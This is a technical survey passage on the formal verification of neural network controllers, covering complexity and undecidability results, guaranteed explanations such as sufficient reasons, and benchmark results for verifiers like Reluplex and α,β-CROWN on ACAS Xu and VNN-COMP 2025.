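This proof uses a very simple specification, in which each input lies between 0 and 1 and the output equals a given number. The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is one of three numbers (one positive, one negative and 0), although the network then needs more layers. Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, and that researchers are unlikely to find a useful class of networks and specifications that avoids it.

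The check is hard because ReLU units can switch between on and off. If the number of these units has a fixed limit, the check takes polynomial time, no matter how many inputs the network has, because the number of on/off patterns is then limited as well.

Sälzer and Lange note that verification stays in NP even if the specification combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", since the short proof can also record which alternative of each "or" is true. Some requirements have no such formula, which is a harder obstacle. Their example is a network that detects broken bones in X-ray images. Nobody can write "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture" as a set of linear inequalities on pixels, so a verifier cannot check that the network recognises all such pictures.

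### A network in a loop

A series of reasonable decisions by an agent can still end badly. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case. The agent is a set of networks that advises a pilot once a second on how to avoid another aircraft. In one encounter, the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second, with the other aircraft roughly 130 feet below. The networks advise a climb at every step and the pilot obeys, but after three seconds the two aircraft are less than 98 feet apart vertically, below the 100-foot minimum. Finding such a failure requires a *closed-loop check*, which follows the agent and its environment together over many steps.

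In Akintunde and colleagues' general model, the state is a list of real numbers. The agent is a ReLU network, or several combined, that maps the state to an action, and the environment then allows a finite number of next states. They write specifications in CTL, a temporal logic for branching futures in which every temporal operator comes with an A, for "on all runs", or an E, for "on some run". The delivery rule becomes AF delivered.

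They proved that no algorithm can decide all questions of the form AF p in this model, even if there is only one starting state and the environment never offers more than one next state. The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. One real number in the state stores the tape to the left of the current cell in its digits, and another stores the tape to the right. Each step of the loop carries out one step of the machine. The agent then eventually reaches the goal exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

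This differs from the undecidability result for planning under partial observation, where the difficulty was finding a policy. Here the policy is already fixed and has no memory of its own. The environment state supplies unlimited memory, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. In one version of the proof, the environment simulates the machine while the agent does nothing, and in another, the agent's network does all the computing. An engineer therefore cannot avoid the result by simplifying only the agent or only the environment.

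Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable. Akintunde and colleagues define a bounded form of CTL in which every temporal operator covers a fixed number of steps, and they give a sound and complete algorithm for checking it. The difficulty of the check depends on the formula. Checking that "nothing bad happens in the first k steps" is coNP-complete, as is checking a single decision. A violation can be described briefly, by one starting state and one path of k steps.

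Other bounded formulas combine "all" and "some", as in "whatever happens next, some later outcome is safe". To prove or disprove such a formula, a checker may need a whole tree of possible futures. If a pilot can react to each piece of advice in three ways, the tree has 3⁶ = 729 branches after six seconds. For bounded CTL as a whole, Akintunde and colleagues proved a lower bound of PSPACE-hardness and an upper bound of coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose complements are in NEXP.

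### Narrow networks and long runs

Akintunde and colleagues place no limit on the size of the network. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, asked what happens if each layer has at most four units. They feed the network's output back in as its next input, over and over, and ask whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a given target region. The answer depends on the time limit:

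- NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols
- NEXP-complete if the limit is written in binary, so that a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 digits
- undecidable if there is no limit

The unary and binary versions of the problem differ only in how the number of steps is written, which changes the size of the input. In binary, adding one digit doubles the number of steps to be considered. Unlike the NP result, the NEXP result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm outright.

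Four units per layer are enough because depth can replace width. A narrow network can do in successive layers what a wide one does at once, as long as it can store what it needs between steps. In this construction, the four units hold the left part of the tape, the right part together with the machine's current state, scratch work, and a record of errors. Checking even a single pass through such a network is NP-complete. The check is still NP-complete with three units per layer and takes polynomial time with one, but its complexity with two is unknown.

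Bournez and colleagues draw the practical lesson that verification gets harder with depth, or with the number of steps, but not with width. That holds for loops, where removing the time limit is enough to move the problem from NP to undecidable. It does not fully hold for a single pass, because Sälzer and Lange's proof uses a network with only one hidden layer, and verification becomes hard as that network gets wider. Limiting only depth or only width does not make the check easy.

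The fourth number, the record of errors, addresses the same difficulty as the inputs of ½. The construction stores a tape of 0s and 1s as a single number in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the leading 1 leaves 0.33, which is the tape without its first symbol. Base 2 would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would share one code.

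Only some numbers are valid codes, and there is a gap between any two of them. Verifiers, however, check convex regions, such as boxes, which contain every point between any two of their points. Most points in a box are not codes for any tape. From such a point, the network might reach the target region by accident, and the verifier would report a success that corresponds to no computation. The network cannot prevent this by first converting every input into a valid code. A ReLU network is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps, so it cannot cross the gaps between codes and would have to convert every point in a convex region to the same code.

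Earlier constructions therefore worked only if the inputs were valid codes. Bournez and colleagues let the network check each digit just before using it. The fourth number starts at 0, rises if a leading digit is neither 1 nor 3, and never falls. The target region requires this number to be 0, so a run that reads an invalid digit cannot reach the target by accident. This check extends the hardness results to the kind of question that verification tools answer. The undecidability result needs only a single starting point, but the other two depend on searching a whole region of starting points.

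The same construction can simulate a universal machine, which runs any program written on its tape. So for one particular network of width four, no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the loop ever reaches the target. The problem can therefore be undecidable even for a single fixed agent, as long as the starting state may vary without limit.

### Rounded numbers, smooth units and transformers

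These loops rely on exact arithmetic. Each time the machine moves along its tape, the network multiplies a number by 4, which also multiplies any rounding error by 4. After 30 moves the error is about 10¹⁸ times as large. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough to store 26 cells of tape.

On real hardware, the state has a finite number of bits, so a run must eventually repeat a state. This makes reachability in a loop decidable in polynomial memory, but state explosion is again a problem. Rounding can even make a single decision harder to check. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that exactly checking networks that compute with small whole numbers is PSPACE-hard when the specifications refer to individual bits.

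A proof about a network that uses exact real numbers does not automatically cover the rounded version that runs on the robot. The verifier may round too. Reluplex, for example, uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues proposed repeating its calculations exactly to make the results more reliable.

Some networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), or the related function tanh. Nobody knows whether exact verification of these networks is decidable. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether an algorithm also exists for statements that include the exponential function has been an open problem since the 1950s. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that exact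 verification of networks with these smooth functions is decidable if and only if such an algorithm exists.

Allowing a small tolerance avoids this question. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that must report a violation if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. An engineer loses little by this, because a report of no violation still proves that every output is more than δ from the forbidden region. With this tolerance, the problem is decidable but NP-complete for all the common smooth functions, even with only six units per layer.

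None of these results covers *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, because transformers also use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Transformers also take texts of any length, whereas the networks above have a fixed number of inputs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that whether a given transformer accepts any text at all is undecidable for transformers with the idealised arithmetic common in theoretical work. With numbers of fixed size, the question is decidable but still NEXP-hard in some cases. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that verifying properties of a simplified type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete.

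A language model also runs in a loop when it writes an answer, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Bournez and colleagues compare their results with work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers can solve harder problems when they are allowed to write more intermediate steps. For both types of network, extra steps add computing power and give a verifier more to check.

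### Verifying arbitrary programs

Rice's theorem, from 1953, provides a more general argument that does not depend on the type of network. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

For any program Q, we can build a controller that keeps the delivery robot at the start while it runs Q in the background, one step per move. If Q halts, the controller sends the robot up and then right, into the hazard. The robot therefore obeys the hazard rule exactly when Q never halts, so a verifier that could correctly decide whether any given controller obeys the rule would solve the halting problem.

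In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue that advanced AI systems can still be verified, because developers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. Developers can build agents from operations already proved to be safe, so that every agent comes with a proof, and they can require every agent to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

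The first proposal is logically sound. A developer can refuse any agent that lacks a proof of compliance, and checking a finished proof is easy compared with finding one. The developer will also refuse some compliant agents because nobody has found a proof for them. How much this matters depends on whether useful agents can be built with such proofs. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it performs well, but it doesn't produce a proof.

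Requiring agents to halt does not by itself make checking them decidable. Suppose a program receives a whole number n, runs Q for n steps, and outputs "enter the hazard" if Q has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs "enter the hazard" for some n means deciding whether Q ever halts, which is the halting problem. If a program is guaranteed to halt, the check is decidable when the program has finitely many possible inputs or a simple enough structure. A single pass through a ReLU network has such a structure, so checking it is only NP-complete even though it has infinitely many possible inputs. An agent meant to run indefinitely, such as a warehouse robot, can be required to finish each decision but not to halt overall.

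Every physical computer has finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to any real controller. In principle, a method could decide whether a controller meets its specification by examining all its states, but a controller with one gigabyte of memory can have 2 to the power of eight billion states, too many to examine in practice.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Theorists design the networks in these proofs to encode puzzles. Networks trained to steer a robot or an aircraft are not designed this way, and no one has proved that they are among the hard cases. The number of undecided units may be far smaller than the total. If only 20 of 300 units can switch within the box being checked, there are at most 2²⁰ linear cases, or about a million. A smaller box usually leaves fewer units undecided, so a verifier can divide a large box and check the pieces. Katz and colleagues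 report that they never had to consider many of the units in their experiments, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

Checking a loop may also be easier for some networks. The construction with four units per layer repeatedly multiplies small differences by 4 until they determine what happens next. Many controllers are meant to shrink such differences, as when they bring a robot back to its route after a small disturbance. Bournez and colleagues believe that a bounded-time check becomes easier if the network never increases the distance between two points, but they have not proved this. They also say that their analysis does not explain how verification tools perform on trained networks, and suggest studying the number of undecided units instead of width or depth.

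Training does not necessarily produce networks that are easy to check. It rewards good performance, and a network can perform well with thousands of units that switch within the region of interest. If such a network complies with its specification, the evidence may be a list of linear cases too long to write down. An engineer usually learns how long the list is only by trying to verify the network.

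## The cost of computing explanations that are guaranteed correct

An explanation can shorten a machine proof only if it matches the agent's policy on every input the proof covers. Some kinds of explanation guarantee this by definition. A *sufficient reason* for a decision, often called an *abductive explanation*, is a set of input features that, when held at their current values, fix the decision whatever values the other features take. Formally, for a policy f and current input x, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S. Checking that a set of features is a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is as hard as verifying the network, and finding a short one can be harder.

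### A three-feature example

Suppose the delivery robot is next to the locked room and a decision tree determines whether it enters. The tree has three yes-or-no features: whether the room is dark, whether someone is inside, and whether the robot has a permit.

- If the room is lit, the robot enters if it has a permit and otherwise stays out.
- If the room is dark and someone is inside, the robot stays out.
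- If the room is dark and nobody is inside, the robot enters if it has a permit and otherwise stays out.

Suppose the room is dark, someone is inside and the robot has no permit. The tree tests the light, then whether anyone is inside, and keeps the robot out. "Dark" and "someone inside" together are a sufficient reason, because the robot stays out of a dark, occupied room with or without a permit. But "no permit" is also a sufficient reason by itself, even though the tree never tested the permit on this input. The path through a tree therefore gives a correct reason, but not always the shortest one.

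Both reasons are *minimal*, meaning that dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. Only "no permit" is a *minimum* reason, meaning that no other reason has fewer features. It also proves that the tree never sends the robot into the room without a permit. The other reason is equally correct, but it does not show what a robot without a permit does when the room is lit.

### Checking a reason is verification

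To check whether S is a sufficient reason, a program holds the features in S at their current values, lets the others vary, and searches for an input that changes the decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives each free feature of a network a lower and an upper limit, so the allowed inputs form a box. The test is then a single-decision check like those in the previous section. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the guarantee to any property of the output, such as "the network does not choose 'right'". Under that definition, the earlier check on the cell beside the locked room tests whether "no permit" is a sufficient reason for not entering from anywhere in the cell.

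The translation also works in the other direction, so the hardness of verification carries over to explanations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that a ReLU network whose features are all 0 or 1 can compute any logical formula. The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for the answer "no" exactly when no input makes the formula true, so checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard, as is verifying a network.

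### Which questions are hard for which models

Barceló and colleagues used complexity to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They compared three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output:

- *Free binary decision diagrams* are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. No path tests the same feature twice.
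- *Perceptrons* are linear models that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.
- *Multilayer perceptrons* are ReLU networks with a yes-or-no output.

They studied four problems for each: checking a sufficient reason, looking for a small one, finding the fewest features that must change to change the decision, and counting the inputs that lead to "yes" when some features have fixed values. For the robot outside the dark, occupied room, two features must change, since a permit or a light alone would not be enough. With no features fixed, the robot's tree outputs "enter" on three of the eight possible inputs.

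Two of the answers involve two more complexity classes, Σ₂ᵖ and #P. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it had instant answers to NP problems. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Theorists believe that the hardest problems in each class are harder than any in NP.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
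|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking a reason on a decision tree is easy because a program can follow every branch the reason allows and see whether they all end in the same decision. Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard even for a tree, where 40 features give about a trillion possible sets of features. A network with the same number of features has as many sets, and checking whether a set is a reason is coNP-complete.

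For a linear model, a program can check a reason by setting every free feature to the value that most opposes the decision and adding up the score. To find a smallest reason, it ranks the features by how much changing each one would weaken the score, and holds the highest-ranked ones fixed. Counting the settings of the free features that preserve the decision is hard because it amounts to counting the combinations of weights that stay within a limit. But Barceló and colleagues show that a program can approximate the count for a linear model efficiently, and can compute it exactly and efficiently when the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither can be done efficiently for networks.

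These results support the belief that networks are harder to explain, but they do not rank trees against linear models, because each is easier on a different question. Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks and, under an unproved assumption, found a difference in complexity between 6-layer and 36-layer networks on the question about changing features. They do not claim that low complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people understand. The complexity classes also do not predict running times. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, warn that measured verification times for trees and networks are hard to compare, because they come from very different software.

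A combination of many small trees can be as hard to explain as a network. For each of the three clauses from the forks, we can build a small tree that votes "yes" if the clause is satisfied. If we add two trees that always vote "no" and let the majority decide, the five trees output "yes" only if all three clauses are satisfied. The same construction works for any number of clauses, so checking a sufficient reason for a vote among trees is coNP-hard even though each tree is easy to read. Boumazouza and colleagues also list random forests, which are large collections of trees, among the models whose abductive explanations are hard to find.

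### Explaining a whole policy

A sufficient reason explains one decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also study *global* sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values determine the decision on every input, regardless of the other features.

A single decision over n features can have roughly 2ⁿ/√n minimal reasons in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues proved that a policy has only one minimal global reason, which a program can find by trying to drop the features one at a time, in any order. This makes the smallest global reason easier to find than the smallest local one for two of the three kinds of model. For decision diagrams, the problem drops from NP-complete to polynomial time. For networks, it drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete, so one verifier call per feature is enough. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports more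 cases in which a program can efficiently compute global explanations with guarantees while the local versions remain hard.

For linear models, by contrast, checking that a feature doesn't matter takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete across all inputs. Suppose a model with whole-number weights outputs "yes" when the score is at least 100, and one feature has weight 1. That feature matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly 99. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For a single input, the other features already have values, so a program only has to add them up.

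Global reasons tend to be long, because a feature can be left out only if it doesn't affect the decision on any input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that they often include nearly all the features. The global reason for the robot's tree includes all three, since each can change the decision in some situation. A global reason can show that a decision ignores certain information, such as a patient's skin colour. It cannot show that the policy follows the permit rule, because it lists which features the policy uses but not how it uses them.

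### Calling a verifier for every feature

Most methods for computing guaranteed explanations of networks use an existing verifier. They start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. Each time, the verifier checks whether the decision stays the same when that feature and all those already dropped vary together. If it does, the feature is irrelevant. If not, the feature stays in the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how the decision could change.

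On the robot's tree, dropping the permit first leads to the reason "dark and someone inside", while dropping the light and the occupancy first leads to "no permit". The checks have to take earlier results into account. In the same situation, changing only the light or only the permit leaves the decision unchanged, but changing both lets the robot in. Boumazouza and colleagues prove in general that features can be irrelevant individually but critical together, so a method cannot drop several at once based on separate checks.

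Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed explanations of this kind for networks in 2019. According to Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, those networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished only two handwritten digits. Their own tool, VeriX, handles larger image classifiers, but its guarantee covers only small changes to the irrelevant pixels, such as 5% of their range. With complete verification, VeriX took 161 seconds on average to explain a small network's classification of a handwritten digit, and about three and a half hours to explain a convolutional network's classification of a traffic sign.

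An incomplete verifier can handle bigger networks. When it returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, which remains correct but may be longer than necessary. In one comparison on digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, out of 784, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. With this approach, each image took about half an hour on a network with 50,960 ReLU units and nearly two and a half hours on one with 106,416.

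Later methods make fewer calls to the verifier. The method in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if it fails. It needs only two calls if every pixel is irrelevant, but nearly two per pixel if none is. Batching and a better pixel order together cut the average time from 439 to 42 seconds for a convolutional digit classifier, and from 1,898 to 251 seconds for a traffic-sign classifier. The average traffic-sign explanation also shrank from 569 to 356 pixels.

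Boumazouza and colleagues avoid the fixed order. Their verifier approximates the network with linear bounds, which limit how much each pixel could contribute to a different decision. These limits can be added together, so the method can drop any group of pixels whose total stays below the current decision's margin. They report the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a deep image network, on small colour photographs. As with VeriX's incomplete checks, the explanations are correct but may include pixels that an exact method would drop.

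Changing the network's design can also help. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network and the model adds the results, so the features contribute separately, as in a linear model. For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier calls to the logarithm of the number of features. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that finding a smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once the small networks may combine even a fixed number of features. According to both papers, verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks, which limits every method that calls one.

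### Explanations without a guarantee

*Attribution methods* score features by how much they seem to influence a decision. A *saliency map* displays these scores as a heat map over an image. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input and uses that model as the explanation. Neither needs a verifier, because both only require running the network on a limited number of inputs. In the VeriX experiments, LIME took 9 seconds for a digit and 8 for a traffic sign, while VeriX took 175 and 854 seconds.

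The scores guarantee nothing about what the network does on inputs that the method never tried, and they can be misleading. In the robot's tree, for example, changing any single feature in the dark, occupied room leaves the decision unchanged. A method that changes one feature at a time would therefore give all three features a score of zero, even though the decision depends on all of them.

Anchors, a related method, looks for parts of an image that are almost sufficient for the network's decision. Wu, Wu and Barrett kept those parts of each image and replaced the rest with other images from the same collection. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations held through all 1,000 replacements per image. In one case, the network classified a "keep right" sign with a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The test shows that "almost sufficient" explanations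 can fail often, but it does not show how VeriX explanations would have done on the same test, because VeriX's guarantee covers only much smaller changes.

Attribution scores can still be useful in a proof if its correctness doesn't depend on them. VeriX uses a sensitivity map to decide which pixels to try dropping first. A poor map makes the explanation longer but not wrong, because the verifier checks every step. With the map, digit explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 when pixels were tried in random order.

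### From one explanation to every input

A guaranteed explanation covers one region of inputs. For the robot's tree, four regions cover all eight inputs:

| If | the robot |
|---|---|
| it has no permit | stays out |
| the room is dark and someone is inside | stays out |
| it has a permit and the room is lit | enters |
| it has a permit and nobody is inside | enters |

These four reasons describe the whole policy, so anything proved about them holds for the tree. Checking the permit rule requires only the first reason, because the rule concerns only inputs without a permit. But an engineer who already knows the rule can have a verifier cover all of those inputs in one check, without searching for an explanation.

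An explanation of a single decision can also mislead readers about whether the robot obeys the rule. Suppose the robot has no permit and stays out. If a minimal reason for this leaves out the permit, as with "dark and someone inside", the robot may still be obeying the rule. If a minimal reason consists of "no permit" and "dark", the policy breaks the rule, because "no permit" alone is not sufficient to keep the robot out, so it must enter without a permit on some other input. The counterexample that VeriX stores for "dark" would be an actual violation. Yet a reader might easily find this explanation reassuring because it mentions the permit.

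Covering all inputs is much harder for networks that read images. An explanation that fixes 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, applies to fewer than one in 10²⁴⁰ possible images, even before VeriX limits how much the other pixels may vary. If the inputs are real numbers, an explanation that fixes even one of them covers a slice with no volume, so no finite number of such explanations can cover a whole box of inputs. Explanations that give ranges instead of exact values avoid this problem. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes regions by linear inequalities and needs only one solver query for each explanation. Its test of larger input sizes used small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units, to reduce time-outs.

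Wu, Wu and Barrett applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. They suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. But the guarantee covers only changes to the pixels outside the explanation, and the weather would also affect the pixels inside it. The guarantee also ensures only that the new estimate is close to the old one, which may itself be wrong. In one of their examples, the network estimated 1.55 metres when the true distance was 1.75.

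Whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway depends on how the controller uses each estimate and where the aircraft goes next. Explanations could help prove that it stays there only if their regions covered every image the camera can produce on any run, and if the resulting movements never took the aircraft off the taxiway. A closed-loop check is still needed, because establishing which images can occur is part of that check.

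## What verification programs achieve on neural controllers

Verification programs can now answer most single-decision questions about small neural controllers within two minutes, and they have answered some questions about image networks with more than 100 million parameters. Closed-loop checks are far more limited and mostly cover small networks over short periods. Most programs use either exact search or bound propagation. Both algorithms determine whether any input in a given region leads to an output in an *unsafe set*, such as the outputs that give "right" the highest score.

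### Exact search over unit states

An exact search sets each undecided ReLU unit to on or off until only linear inequalities remain. With hundreds of undecided units, there are too many combinations to try, so good programs postpone these choices as long as possible.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, treats each unit's input and output as separate variables. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear inequalities, ignoring the rule that links the two variables. If a unit ends up with, for example, an input of 2 and an output of 0, Reluplex changes one of the two numbers so that they match. This may break an inequality, which it repairs next. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after repairing the same unit five times.

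If every case ends in a contradiction, the region contains no unsafe input, but a solution to any case is a counterexample. Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take, so in many experiments splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties. Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds, while none of the others solved more than three with a four-hour limit.

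### Bounds and branching

Bound propagation computes an *enclosure*, a set that contains every output the network can produce from the region and possibly some that it can't. If the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the network is safe on the whole region. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces. To prove a violation, a program usually has to find a specific input and run the network on it.

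Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The output is a + b, and any output of 1.5 or more is unsafe. The simplest method gives each unit a lower and an upper limit and adds them up:

| Input region | a | b | Enclosure of a + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | unknown |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | safe |
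| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | safe |

The first row is inconclusive because the calculation treats a and b as independent, although they can never both be positive. Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. Both halves are safe, so the whole region is too.

Straight-line bounds give the same result without a split. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels out and the output is at most 1. In general, if the weighted sum z entering a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

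max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A program passes such lines through the network layer by layer, keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs.

*Branch and bound* combines the two steps. The program computes an enclosure, splits the problem if the result is unknown, and repeats for each piece. It can split the input region, which works well for a controller with five inputs, or split on whether a unit is on or off, which suits images with thousands of pixels. Once every unit in a piece is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer. The method can therefore be complete for ReLU networks, although in the worst case it creates as many pieces as an exact search. It is usually faster because it can dismiss large pieces early and graphics processors can compute bounds for many pieces at once.

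Marzari and colleagues compared several verification programs on networks trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and fly in formation. Bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

### ACAS Xu, one decision at a time

The best-studied neural controller is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a table of more than 2 gigabytes that lists the best advice for each situation. Because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes.

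Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

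Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of single decisions. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 minutes each on average. Proving a property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the remaining four. Another property took 50 hours for a single network, and one property remained unresolved. Altogether, the completed checks took about ten days.

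Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The verifier had correctly found violations of a requirement that did not match what the engineers wanted.

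Current programs are much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same ten properties, which make 186 cases when the first four are checked on all 45 networks. Each program had 116 seconds per case. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, resolved all 186, including the one that Reluplex never resolved. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Faster computers account for part of the improvement, but nnenum did not use a graphics processor.

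### Larger networks

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020, and planned the 2026 edition for July in Lisbon. In 2025, seven programs competed on 16 main sets of questions and nine additional ones. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It answered 2,575 of 2,699 questions in the main sets, compared with 2,437 for NeuralSAT and 2,092 for PyRAT, which came next. All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN left open were about image classifiers. The overall success rate of 95% is somewhat flattering, since 1,080 of the questions concerned two text classifiers with only 128 ReLU units each. Results for some of the main and additional sets show how much the difficulty varies:

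| Type of network | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Encoded logic puzzles | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

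A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one or a few pixels to change, which probably leaves most units fixed as either active or inactive. The transformers use attention, which isn't piecewise linear, and the people who set the transformer questions had removed any that a basic bound could answer.

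The logic puzzles are random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, turned into ReLU networks with one hidden layer by nearly the same translation used in the proofs that verification is NP-hard. Three programs solved all 100 puzzles. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, since satisfiability solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily. Finding a violation can be much easier than proving there is none. PyRAT, for example, found all 50 violations but proved compliance for only 9 of the 50 networks that comply.

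### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A program that never gave a wrong answer would be trustworthy even if it often returned "unknown". Kaulen and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to tell which answers were wrong. Different processors round numbers differently, so an input could violate a property on a contestant's machine but not on the organisers'. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and once accepting those within a millionth of a violation.

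| Program | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox made the most errors, but it tests sampled inputs, and its "safe" results are not presented as proofs. For the other programs, a "safe" result that is wrong only under the tolerance rule may still be a valid proof, because an output can come within a millionth of the unsafe set without entering it.

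One set of 50 questions removes this doubt because its creators hid a counterexample in each question, so any "safe" result should be wrong. CORA returned "safe" 18 times and NeuralSAT 12 times. Both programs still earned points for these results under the exact rule, and only the tolerance rule counted them as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore using the known answers in future competitions.

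For most questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. Even a program with no recorded wrong answers may therefore be unsound. Both bugs and rounding inside the verifier can cause false proofs. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

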